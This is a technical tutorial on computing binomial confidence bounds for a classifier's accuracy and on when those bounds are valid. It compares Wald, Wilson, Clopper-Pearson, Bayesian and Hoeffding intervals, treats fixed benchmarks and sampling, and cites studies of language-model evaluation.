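# Binomial confidence bounds on a classifier's accuracy: how to compute them and when they are valid

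## Trials, accuracy and what a confidence bound says

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as marking an email as spam or not spam, or predicting rain or no rain from a morning's weather readings. Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 20 randomly drawn inputs and it gets 18 right. Its accuracy on those inputs is 90%, but that is only a loose estimate of its accuracy on all the inputs it might be given, because a classifier that is right 80% of the time would get 18 or more right on about one such test in five. A binomial confidence bound puts limits on how far off the estimate may be.

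Each of the 20 scored attempts is a trial, worth 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The true accuracy p is the probability that a trial drawn in the stated way is correct. The observed accuracy is the number of correct trials k divided by the number of trials n, here 18/20. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, draws the same distinction for errors, using a weather classifier that always predicts "no rain". It is wrong on 38 of 100 days, but its true error rate might be 50%. With a true error rate of 50%, so few errors would occur in only about 1 in 100 such samples, but it remains possible.

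An observed accuracy is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates a quantity by averaging over random samples. The lecture slides *Monte Carlo Methods*, from a computer science course at Brown University, estimate π this way by scattering random points over a unit square, finding the share that lands within distance 1 of one corner, and multiplying by four. The estimate is 3.33 with twelve points and 3.1418 with ten million.

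### How the count scatters

If the trials are independent and all have the same p, the binomial distribution gives the chance of every possible count:

P(k correct out of n) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The factor p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) is the probability of one particular sequence with k right answers and n − k wrong ones, and C(n, k) is the number of such sequences. Two wrong answers can fall among 20 trials in 190 ways, so the chance that a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% scores exactly 18 out of 20, or 90%, is 190 × 0.9^18 × 0.1^2 = 28.5%.

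| True accuracy p | Chance of exactly 18 of 20 | Chance of 18 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.90 | 28.5% | 67.7% |
| 0.95 | 18.9% | 92.5% |

Getting 18 right answers would be very unlikely if the true accuracy were 60%, and unlikely if it were 70%. It would not be surprising at 80% or 95%.

A single trial has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The variances of independent trials add up, so the count has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n gives the observed accuracy, which therefore has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). This is called the standard error, and it measures the typical size of the scatter. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) gives the same expression for a classifier's test error rate. The two match because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the expression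 unchanged.

At p = 0.9 and n = 20, the standard error is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points. It is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes 80 trials and cutting it to a tenth takes 2,000. The two estimates of π follow the same rule. Their standard errors are about 0.47 with twelve points and 0.0005 with ten million, and both estimates were within one standard error of the true value.

In a binomial confidence bound, n is the number of trials for the rate being estimated, which may be smaller than the number of inputs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which human readers mark 300 of 2,000 texts as cases of interest and a model finds 264 of those 300. The share it finds is 0.88, with a standard error of 0.019. Here n is 300, because the other 1,700 texts don't make the estimate more precise.

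In practice the tester does not know p and uses the observed accuracy instead. With 20 right out of 20, this gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 trials leave the true accuracy uncertain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a real language-model benchmark of 20 questions. So a standard error describes the scatter well enough but does not by itself give a trustworthy bound.

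### What the 95% refers to

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed procedure computes from the data. For 18 correct out of 20, the procedure in Clopper and Pearson's *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934) gives 68.3% to 98.8% at the 95% level. The 95% level means that if the test were repeated on many new samples, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the classifier's true accuracy, p. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of lying between 68.3% and 98.8%.

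Jerzy Neyman, who set out the general theory of such intervals, rejected that reading. *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (Neyman, 1937) treats the quantity to be estimated as an unknown constant, like the 1,000th decimal of π. A person may not know the digit, but no experiment makes it random. The sample is random, and so are the limits computed from it. Before the tester draws the 20 inputs, the limits have some probability of enclosing p. Afterwards, p is either between 68.3% and 98.8% or it is not. Neyman compares the statistician to a casino owner who knows how often the casino wins at roulette, but who gets no help in guessing how the gamblers had bet from seeing where the ball stopped.

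The 95% is therefore the procedure's success rate over many uses. Neyman adds that the uses need not be repetitions of one problem. If someone computes many 95% intervals for different problems, such as spam filters and crop trials, and uses a valid procedure each time, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value.

The difference matters when the tester has other evidence about the classifier. Suppose the tester knows from long experience that classifiers of this kind rarely exceed 60% accuracy. An interval from 68.3% to 98.8% then probably doesn't contain the true accuracy, even though the 95% still holds for the procedure.

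A Bayesian credible interval does give the probability that p lies in the computed range. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before the data, and updates it with the binomial formula. With a prior that treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, 18 correct out of 20 gives p a 95% probability of lying between 69.6% and 97.0%. The tester with long experience would start from a very different prior and get a much lower range. Neyman objected that in most problems the parameter is not random and nobody knows its prior distribution, though he accepted the method as sound within other theories of probability, such as Harold Jeffreys's. The choice of prior can change the interval substantially with 20 trials but seldom does with several thousand.

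Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value when the sampling is repeated. The nominal level, written 1 − α, is the coverage the procedure is meant to have, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The actual coverage can differ from the nominal level, and one can calculate it for any given p. When p = 0.9 and n = 20, for example, Clopper and Pearson's 95% interval contains 0.9 if the count is 15 or more; at 14 its upper limit is only 88.1%. By the binomial formula, the probability of a count of 15 or more is 98.9%, so that is the actual coverage. Because counts are whole numbers, no ordinary procedure can have exactly 95% coverage at every p. The coverage of Clopper and Pearson's interval is always at least 95%.

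The usual textbook interval, which runs about two estimated standard errors either side of the observed accuracy, often has coverage below its nominal level. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 trials a nominal 95% interval of this type covers the true accuracy p 95.2% of the time at p = 0.106 but only 91.1% at p = 0.107. Bowyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they drew 100 true accuracies at random, generated 200 artificial test results for each at each of four sample sizes, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 trials, the nominal 95% textbook intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Credible intervals did well in the same simulation, but the true accuracies came from the distribution used as the prior, which guarantees that credible intervals reach their nominal level on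 average.

### A range or a floor

A two-sided interval limits p from above and below. A buyer who needs a classifier to be good enough needs only the lower limit, so a claim that it is "at least X% accurate" calls for a one-sided lower confidence bound, a number that lies at or below the true accuracy in a stated share of repetitions. Neyman described the same need in seed testing, where one wants the lowest percentage of germinating grains that it is possible to guarantee. For a defect rate, the useful limit is the upper one. Subtracting an upper bound on a classifier's error rate from 100% gives a lower bound on its accuracy.

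The usual equal-tailed 95% two-sided interval allows a 2.5% risk of missing the true accuracy on each side. A 95% lower bound puts the whole 5% on one side, so it can be higher. For 18 correct out of 20, the exact lower bound is 71.7%, which is the value of p at which the chance of getting 18 or more correct is 5%. The exact two-sided interval starts at 68.3%. The claim "at least 70% accurate, with 95% confidence" is therefore supported by the lower bound but not by the two-sided interval. The tester has to choose between them before seeing the count, because choosing afterwards would let them pick whichever gives the answer they want.

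Each end of a 90% two-sided interval is a 95% one-sided bound, as Lu (2020) notes in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide to detector testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For 17 successes in 20, Lu uses an approximate formula to get a 90% interval from 0.72 to 0.98, so one can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 72%. *KinyaMed* (2026), which specifies accuracy requirements for a classifier with classes such as CRITICAL and ROUTINE, uses a stricter rule. It counts a threshold as met only when the lower end of a 95% two-sided interval, which is a 97.5% one-sided bound, is above it.

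Under either rule, an observed rate past a threshold may not be enough to show that the true rate is past it too. In an example from *Confidence intervals*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, 13% of a sample of 200 units are defective. The 95% lower bound on the true defect rate is 9.6%, so the sample does not establish that the true rate exceeds 10%.

### When the count is binomial

All of these numbers are calculated on the assumption that the count follows the binomial distribution. The textbook chapter *The Binomial Distribution* lists the requirements: a fixed number of trials, two possible outcomes for each, and independent trials run under identical conditions, so that every trial has the same success probability. In addition, nobody may have used the test trials to choose or adjust the classifier.

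The number of trials has to be fixed in advance. A tester breaks this condition by watching the running score and stopping as soon as it looks good. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% has a 21% chance of scoring 90% or better over twenty trials. If the tester checks the score from the tenth trial onwards and stops as soon as it reaches 90%, the chance of stopping with such a score is at least 38%, because that is the chance of having reached 90% at the tenth trial.

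The two-outcome condition means that every trial is scored as right or wrong. Partial credit violates it, for example when a grader gives half a mark for an answer with the right method but the wrong sum. Measurements such as a detector's response time also violate it, and for these Lu uses the mean and standard deviation of the recorded values. A timeout or a refusal to answer is fine as long as the tester decides beforehand whether it counts as right or wrong.

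The binomial model requires every trial to have the same success probability, p, which is possible even when some inputs are harder than others. If the tester draws each input at random from the same population, the chance of a right answer before each draw is p, the average over easy and hard inputs. The condition fails if the provider swaps in a new version of the classifier after the tenth trial. It also fails when the items are a fixed list, because each item then has its own success probability. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats a benchmark of this kind, in which a language model attempts every problem several times. In the extreme case, a classifier always gets 18 of the 20 items right and always gets the other two wrong. Every rerun then gives 18, so the results don't vary at all, although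 the binomial standard error is 6.7 points.

Trials are independent when the result of one carries no information about the result of another. Days of weather are not independent, since a wet Tuesday makes a wet Wednesday more likely. Langford accepts independence as a reasonable approximation only for days that are well apart. Asking a language model to judge the same item repeatedly violates independence badly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared a binomial model of repeated judgments with one that allows for correlation within items. Across 42 settings, the binomial interval for the false acceptance rate never contained the value computed from human labels. On one of the two datasets, the binomial intervals were about a twelfth as wide as the other model's, because the binomial model counted each repeated judgment as independent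 evidence.

Sources disagree about how far independence can be checked. Langford calls the independent drawing of examples the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and all his results there depend on it. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) says the binomial is unusual among statistical models because one can often be sure that it describes the process accurately. Each is right about some situations. A tester who picks inputs from a large pool with a random number generator ensures independence, but one who inherits a file of 20 examples has to find out how they were chosen, and often cannot.

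The last condition is that the classifier was fixed before the trials were drawn. In Langford's setup, a learner commits to a classifier without knowing the test examples, and a verifier then draws them and computes the bound. A developer who tries ten versions on the same 20 items and reports the best one has chosen the classifier after the items were drawn. If each version has a true accuracy of 80% and their scores are independent, the best of the ten gets 18 or more right about 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a single version. The developer's bound is computed the same way, but its 95% confidence level no longer applies.

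## Deciding which accuracy the bound is about

Suppose a tester reports 80 right answers in 100 trials. Three different tests could have produced that count, and each estimates something different.

If the tester draws 100 items at random from a large population, such as a company's emails for the year, and runs the classifier once on each, the fraction correct estimates generalized accuracy, the expected accuracy over the whole population. If the 100 items are instead a fixed list, such as a published benchmark, the fraction correct estimates benchmark accuracy, the expected accuracy on those items. If the tester runs the classifier 100 times on a single item, the fraction correct estimates the success rate on that item, not on any other. This last test makes sense only if the answer can vary from run to run, either because the tester adds random noise to the input or because a language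 model picks its words partly at random (random decoding).

A standard error measures scatter over repetitions of the test, so it depends on what a repetition would change.

| Target | What a repetition changes | Standard error for 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | The items, and any randomness in the answers | 4.0 points |
| Benchmark accuracy | Only the randomness in the answers | Between 0 and 4.0 points |
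| Success rate on one input | Only the noise or the decoding | 4.0 points |

The single-input case is the simplest because every trial has the same success probability and the tester can draw the noise independently each time. Randomized smoothing relies on this to compute a bound at each input. The other two cases are easy to confuse because both involve many items and often the same score.

### The two accuracies in NIST AI 800-3

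Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). They define benchmark accuracy as performance conditional on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. They tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

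NIST's *New Report*, which announces the document, compares several ways of computing the estimates on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest averages all the scores and divides their standard deviation by √n. The second, which NIST calls regression-free, runs each item several times and computes the estimates from the item averages. The third, a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), estimates a difficulty for every item and an ability for every language model, and assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution.

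The choice of method barely changes the accuracy estimates, but it changes their uncertainty much more. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gives much wider intervals than the regression-free method because it includes variation between items, as if repeating the evaluation would draw new ones. For generalized accuracy, the simple average's intervals are valid. The regression-free method's intervals are narrower because repeated runs average out some of the randomness in the answers, and the GLMM's are narrower still. The GLMM's extra precision depends on its assumptions about the items, although NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

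Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than valid intervals for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the choice of items, so two language models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. For example, a buyer may be able to tell which model scores higher on GPQA-Diamond but not which is better at questions of that kind.

### Items of unequal difficulty

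Some items are harder than others, so each item i has its own success probability p_i. The binomial model still holds if the tester draws each item independently at random and runs it once, because every trial then has the same chance of success p, the average of p_i over the population. That chance determines the distribution of a trial scored 0 or 1, so the trials are identically distributed.

If a classifier always gets 80% of the items in a large population right and always gets the other 20% wrong, the number it gets right in a random sample of 100 is binomial with p = 0.8. The standard error of its measured accuracy is then 4 percentage points.

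All of that scatter comes from which items the tester draws. If the tester instead keeps one such set of 100 items as a fixed benchmark, with 80 that the classifier always gets right and 20 that it always gets wrong, every rerun gives exactly 80 correct and the real standard error is zero.

For fixed items with independent runs, the variance of the count is the sum of the separate variances p_i(1 − p_i), so the variance of the observed accuracy is

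Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n²

Write p̄ for the average of the p_i, which is the benchmark accuracy. Since Σp_i² equals n·p̄² plus the sum of squared differences from p̄, the variance can be rewritten as

p̄(1 − p̄)/n − Σ(p_i − p̄)²/n²

The first term is the binomial variance. The second can't be negative, so the real variance is never more than the binomial value, and the two are equal only when all items are equally hard. The more the items differ, the larger the gap. Each of these benchmarks has 100 items and an accuracy of 80%:

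| Success probabilities of the 100 items | Binomial standard error | Real standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.80 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 50 at 1.00, 50 at 0.60 | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 75 at 0.98, 25 at 0.26 | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 80 at 1.00, 20 at 0.00 | 4.0 points | 0 points |

Real benchmarks can be close to the bottom of this table. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. They also computed each model's interval as if its 495 runs were independent trials. For the fixed set of problems, this interval was about twice as wide as it should have been. For new problems, it was about half as wide as it should have been, because the 495 runs covered only 99 problems.

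Two tasks with the same average score can also differ in how much of the variation comes from repeated runs and how much from differences between questions. In NIST's data, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another in difficulty. A score of 83% is therefore more repeatable on the table task if the questions stay fixed.

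A tester who has run each item only once can't tell which row of the table applies, because one result per item doesn't determine p_i. Repeated runs can separate the two kinds of variation. Without them, the binomial standard error is a safe overestimate for benchmark accuracy. If the classifier is deterministic, as ordinary image and spam classifiers are, a single run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly, so an interval makes sense only for its accuracy on other items.

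### Exact bounds when the items are fixed

The exact lower bound, also called the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, is 71.7% for 18 right out of 20. The tester wants to use it as a lower bound on p̄, the average success probability of 20 fixed items that may differ in difficulty. A smaller variance does not by itself guarantee that the bound stays valid, because the bound depends on the tail of the distribution.

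The binomial lower bound almost always remains valid when items differ in difficulty. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that, among all sets of probabilities with the same average p̄, equal ones make a count of k or more most likely, provided that k is at least n·p̄ + 1. For the bound of 71.7%, n·p̄ + 1 is 15.3, and the observed count is 18. Unequal difficulty can therefore only reduce the chance of a score that high, so the bound is still valid.

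The condition fails when exactly one trial is correct. Suppose a classifier always gets 19 of the 20 items wrong and has a 5.12% chance of getting the last one right. Its average accuracy is 0.256%, and it scores one right answer 5.12% of the time. If its chance on every item were 0.256%, it would score at least one right answer 5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson bound for one right answer in 20 is also 0.256%, so if the average accuracy is just under that figure, the bound exceeds it slightly more than 5% of the time.

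Mattner and Tasto (2014) calculated the size of this effect in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*. With 20 trials, the nominal 95% bound has an actual confidence level of 94.88%, and the level never falls below 94.87% for any number of trials. Replacing the lower bound for a count of 1 with α/n, which is 0.05/20 = 0.25% here, and leaving the other bounds unchanged restores the full 95%. The same correction works at any confidence level of 75% or more. For an upper bound on accuracy, only the limit for a count of n − 1 changes, to 1 − α/n.

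The error is tiny. Mattner and Tasto list several papers that wrongly claimed the one-sided bounds were valid for unequal probabilities, although R. A. Agnew had pointed out the failure in 1974. They trace the mistake to an unclear remark by Hoeffding about tests.

The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval needs no adjustment at confidence levels of 50% or more. At 95%, the lower limit's risk of failing rises from 2.5% to about 2.53% in a narrow range of very low accuracies, but the upper limit can't fail there, so the total risk stays far below 5%. Some other exact two-sided intervals lack this property. Mattner and Tasto give a counterexample with two trials for an interval based on a method of Theodore Sterne's.

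At confidence levels below 75%, counts above 1 may need changing too. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give a formula that holds at every level. Let a be the probability that a binomial count with n trials and success probability (k − 1)/n is k or more. The lower bound is then:

- 0, if k = 0;
- the Clopper-Pearson bound, if k ≥ 1 and α is at most a;
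- k/n − (1 − α)/(n(1 − a)), if k ≥ 1 and α is greater than a.

For k = 1, a is zero and the last line reduces to α/n, the same correction as before. For every larger k, a is at least 1/4, so the ordinary bound remains valid at all the usual confidence levels. With 18 right out of 20, a is 0.40, far above an α of 0.05. At confidence levels of 75% or more, the formula gives the highest bounds of any valid method that uses only the count and never lowers the bound as the count rises.

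It is also much tighter than Hoeffding's general-purpose inequality of 1963, which is valid for independent trials with unequal success probabilities too. For 18 correct out of 20, Hoeffding's lower bound is only 62.6%.

If the tester drew the 20 items at random, 71.7% is a lower bound on generalized accuracy. If the items are fixed, it is a lower bound on benchmark accuracy, and usually a conservative one.

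### Testing a random part of a benchmark

Running a whole benchmark can be expensive. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, cite a cost of $9,337 to run one language model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. A tester may therefore run the model on a random sample of the items and estimate its score on all of them.

Suppose the benchmark has N = 1,000 items, the tester draws n = 500 without drawing any item twice, and the classifier is deterministic. If it would get K of the 1,000 right, the count in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution:

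P(k correct out of n) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

The denominator is the number of ways to choose 500 items, and the numerator is the number of those that contain exactly k of the K right ones. The draws are not independent. Every right item that comes out leaves fewer right ones behind, so a lucky start makes later luck less likely. As a result the sample scatters less than a binomial count does. Its standard error is the binomial one multiplied by a finite-population correction:

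√(p(1 − p)/n) · √((N − n)/(N − 1))

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which studies how to shrink benchmarks, uses the same factor. At an accuracy of 80%, the binomial standard error for 500 items is 1.79 points and the correction is 0.71, so the real standard error is 1.27 points. The 500 items are worth as much as 999 independent trials. The correction depends on the share of the benchmark in the sample:

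| Items drawn from 1,000 | Binomial standard error | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.94 points | 8.86 points |
| 500 | 1.79 points | 1.27 points |
| 900 | 1.33 points | 0.42 points |
| 1,000 | 1.26 points | 0 points |

The tester gets a bound by finding the smallest K that would give the observed count or higher at least 5% of the time. If 400 of the 500 are right, the lower bound on the full benchmark score is about 77.8%, compared with about 76.8% from the binomial bound. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, give a cruder margin that doesn't depend on the accuracy. With 95% confidence, the sample score is within √((N − n)/(2nN) · ln 40) of the full score, which is 4.3 points here. The formula gives 4.1 points for a random 1,000 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that they ran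 in full on six language models.

The binomial bound is safe here except in the case already described. Suppose a classifier gets one of the 391 items in a benchmark right, and the tester draws 20 items. The sample includes the correctly classified item 5.1% of the time, and the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is then just above the true score. The α/n repair works here too, because a hypergeometric count has the same distribution as a sum of independent trials with suitable unequal probabilities.

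The correction applies in full only if the classifier is deterministic. If its answers vary from run to run, the correction doesn't apply to the part of the variance that comes from the answers. In the extreme case where every item has a success probability of 0.8, the standard error for benchmark accuracy stays at 1.79 points, because it makes no difference which items the tester draws. *CleanScore* (2026), on auditing benchmarks, similarly notes that scoring every item removes the uncertainty from sampling items but may leave randomness in the outputs. The correction doesn't apply at all to generalized accuracy, because if the 1,000 items are a random sample from a wider population, 500 of them are just a sample of 500 from that population.

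All of this requires a random draw. Kawano and colleagues simulated what happens without one, using a dataset of language model answers that people had rated. They made rejected answers about twice as likely to enter the sample as the others, then computed intervals as if the draw had been random. The estimates were biased, and the 95% intervals covered the true average far less than 95% of the time. The bias remained as the sample grew, even though larger samples give narrower intervals.

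### Whether a benchmark is a sample at all

A tester who samples emails from a log can say what the population is, but the questions in a hand-built benchmark usually weren't drawn from any list. Researchers disagree about whether an interval for generalized accuracy means anything in that case.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen super-population, because people rarely care about the particular questions and want to know about the underlying skill. A classifier that scored well because the questions happened to suit it would do worse on the next set. Treating the questions as a sample makes it possible to estimate how much the score varies with the questions drawn.

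*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) takes the opposing view, that a complete set of results is a population rather than a sample. It considers language models that screen research abstracts for systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question. Once a team has the right label and the model's label for every abstract in a review, it has the complete population, and any confidence interval must make clear which population it refers to. The paper does recommend intervals when a team tests the model on a random subset of the abstracts to decide whether to use it on the rest.

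The two views are more compatible than they seem because they address different questions. Ye recommends the fixed-benchmark target for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the super-population target when the problems represent a wider range of tasks. Kawano and colleagues prefer to treat the evaluation set as a finite population, partly because accuracy on that set can be defined without assuming where the items came from and means the same thing when the system's users change.

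Published intervals already follow both practices. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work on business software, reports a 95% interval computed from five complete runs over the same tasks, so the interval reflects only the variation between runs. Using it to predict accuracy on new tasks would be overconfident.

Miller's assumption is harder to defend when a benchmark's questions weren't chosen by anything like a random draw. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 27% of the benchmarks in that review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items are easy to get. Suppose a benchmark's questions all come from one easily available exam, or exclude every question that an older model could answer. The interval still allows for chance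 variation among questions chosen this way, but not for the difference between those questions and the ones a user will ask. That difference could be many times larger than the standard error, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

Zhou and colleagues faced this difficulty with their programming problems, which were the most recent ones on a public website. They describe the set as a census of one time window, call the super-population reading an idealisation, and report uncertainty for both targets. When the target was accuracy on new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard of 16 models were too close to separate at the 95% level. That result applies to new problems only to the extent that they resemble those the website published in that period.

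## Computing the bound

Once a tester has decided which accuracy the bound is about and has collected independent trials, the calculation needs only the number right, the number of trials, the confidence level and a method. The methods give noticeably different results on a small test, but the differences nearly disappear as the test grows. This section applies each method to 18 right out of 20 and to 900 right out of 1,000, both an observed accuracy of 90%. Unless stated otherwise, the intervals are two-sided 95% intervals, so z, the number of standard errors on each side, is 1.96.

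### Wald and Wilson

Statisticians call the usual textbook interval the Wald interval. With p̂ for the observed accuracy k/n, it is

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 18 correct out of 20, the Wald interval is 0.900 ± 1.96 × 0.067, or 76.9% to 103.1%. The upper limit is impossible. The lower limit is too high, and this error does more harm because the number looks reasonable. The standard error of 6.7 points is right for a classifier whose true accuracy is 90%. At a true accuracy of 76.9%, the standard error is 9.4 points, and the classifier gets 18 or more right 12.5% of the time. At a proper lower limit for a 95% interval, that chance would be 2.5%. For 900 out of 1,000, the Wald interval is 88.1% to 91.9%, which is close to what the better methods give.

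Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 corrects the standard error. The tester considers each possible accuracy p in turn, computes the standard error for that p, and keeps p if the observed accuracy lies within z standard errors of it. Statisticians call this inverting a test, here the score test. The limits are the two values of p for which the distance is exactly z standard errors:

(p̂ − p)² = z² · p(1 − p)/n

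Collecting the powers of p turns this into a quadratic equation:

(1 + z²/n) · p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) · p + p̂² = 0

For 18 out of 20, z²/n is 0.192, so the equation is 1.192p² − 1.992p + 0.81 = 0. Its solutions, 0.699 and 0.972, are the ends of the Wilson interval. For 900 out of 1,000, the interval is 88.0% to 91.7%.

The Wilson interval for 18 correct out of 20 is centered at 83.6%, below the observed accuracy of 90%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, explain that the midpoint is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²). Since z² is about 4, this is nearly the accuracy the classifier would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. For teaching, they proposed a simpler interval that adds these four trials and then applies the Wald formula. With 20 correct out of 24, it runs from 68.4% to 98.2%. The general Agresti-Coull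 interval adds z² trials instead of four and runs from 68.7% to 98.4%. It always contains the Wilson interval, so it is slightly wide but safe to use when calculating by hand.

### Clopper-Pearson

The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation in Wilson's method. For a classifier that gets k test examples right, the lower limit is the accuracy at which getting k or more right has probability α/2, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which getting k or fewer right has probability α/2. For 18 right out of 20, the 95% interval is 68.3% to 98.8%, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 68.3% gets 18 or more right 2.5% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 98.8% gets 18 or fewer right 2.5% of the time. For 900 out of 1,000, the interval is 88.0% to 91.8%.

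Software computes these limits from the beta distribution, which has two shape parameters and covers the range from 0 to 1. We can simulate n trials by drawing n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting a trial as correct if its number is at most p. The count is then k or more exactly when the k-th smallest number is at most p, and that number follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. The lower limit is therefore the α/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), the value below which a share α/2 of the distribution lies. By the same reasoning, the upper limit is the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). If every answer is wrong, the lower limit is 0, and if every answer is right, the upper limit is 1.

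### A lower bound step by step

To find the one-sided lower bound for 18 out of 20, the tester looks for the accuracy p at which

P(18 or more) = 190 · p^18 · (1 − p)² + 20 · p^19 · (1 − p) + p^20 = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 right answers. At p = 0.72 they are 4.03%, 1.09% and 0.14%, which add up to 5.26%. That is slightly too high, so the bound must be slightly lower. Since the total rises steadily with p, trial and error finds the answer quickly:

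| Trial value of p | Chance of 18 or more right |
|---|---|
| 0.700 | 3.5% |
| 0.750 | 9.1% |
| 0.720 | 5.3% |
| 0.717 | 5.0% |

The 95% lower bound is 71.7%, which is the 5% quantile of Beta(18, 3). In Python, SciPy's `beta.ppf(0.05, 18, 3)` computes it. For 900 correct out of 1,000, `beta.ppf(0.05, 900, 101)` gives a bound of 88.3%.

### Bayesian intervals and Hoeffding's inequality

Bayesian intervals also come from beta quantiles. With a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally plausible, the updated distribution for p is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). For 18 correct out of 20, its middle 95% is the range given earlier, 69.6% to 97.0%. The Jeffreys prior puts somewhat more weight on accuracies near 0 and 1 and gives Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). The Jeffreys interval for the same data is 71.6% to 97.9%. It always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

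Cameron (2010), in *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy*, recommends the uniform prior but found almost no difference between the two priors in performance over many samples, for true proportions from 2.5% to 97.5%. For a single result of 18 out of 20, their lower limits still differ by two percentage points.

Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 works differently. For independent trials it limits the chance that the observed accuracy exceeds the true one by t or more to at most e^(−2nt²), and the same limit holds for falling short by t or more. Setting the two chances to add up to α gives

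p̂ ± √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

For 18 correct out of 20, the interval is 59.6% to 100%, with the upper end capped at 100%. It is this wide because the formula sets the width without using the observed accuracy, allowing for as much scatter as a classifier with 50% accuracy would have. The advantage is that the formula also works with partial credit, since scores may take any value from 0 to 1.

| Method | 18 of 20 | 900 of 1,000 |
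|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Agresti-Coull | 68.7% to 98.4% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Jeffreys | 71.6% to 97.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 88.0% to 91.8% |
| Hoeffding | 59.6% to 100% | 85.7% to 94.3% |

With 1,000 trials, only Hoeffding's interval is noticeably wider than the others, and the gap grows as accuracy rises. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that when errors are rare, the width of a good interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, not 1/√n. For 999 correct out of 1,000, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is 99.4% and Hoeffding's is 95.6%.

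### Why coverage is uneven

Despite its common name, the "exact" interval, Clopper-Pearson usually covers more than the stated 95%, because 20 trials allow only 21 possible scores and therefore only 21 possible lower bounds. Suppose the true accuracy is just below 71.7%. The 95% lower bound is too high if the classifier scores 18, 19 or 20, which happens 5% of the time. If the true accuracy is just above 71.7%, a score of 18 no longer causes a miss, and the risk drops suddenly:

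| True accuracy | Scores that make the bound too high | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 71.7% | 18, 19, 20 | 95.0% |
| Just above 71.7% | 19, 20 | 98.8% |
| Just below 78.4% | 19, 20 | 95.0% |
| Just above 78.4% | 20 | 99.2% |
| Just below 86.1% | 20 | 95.0% |
| Above 86.1% | None | 100% |

Between the jumps, coverage slides back down to 95%. It equals 95% only at isolated points.

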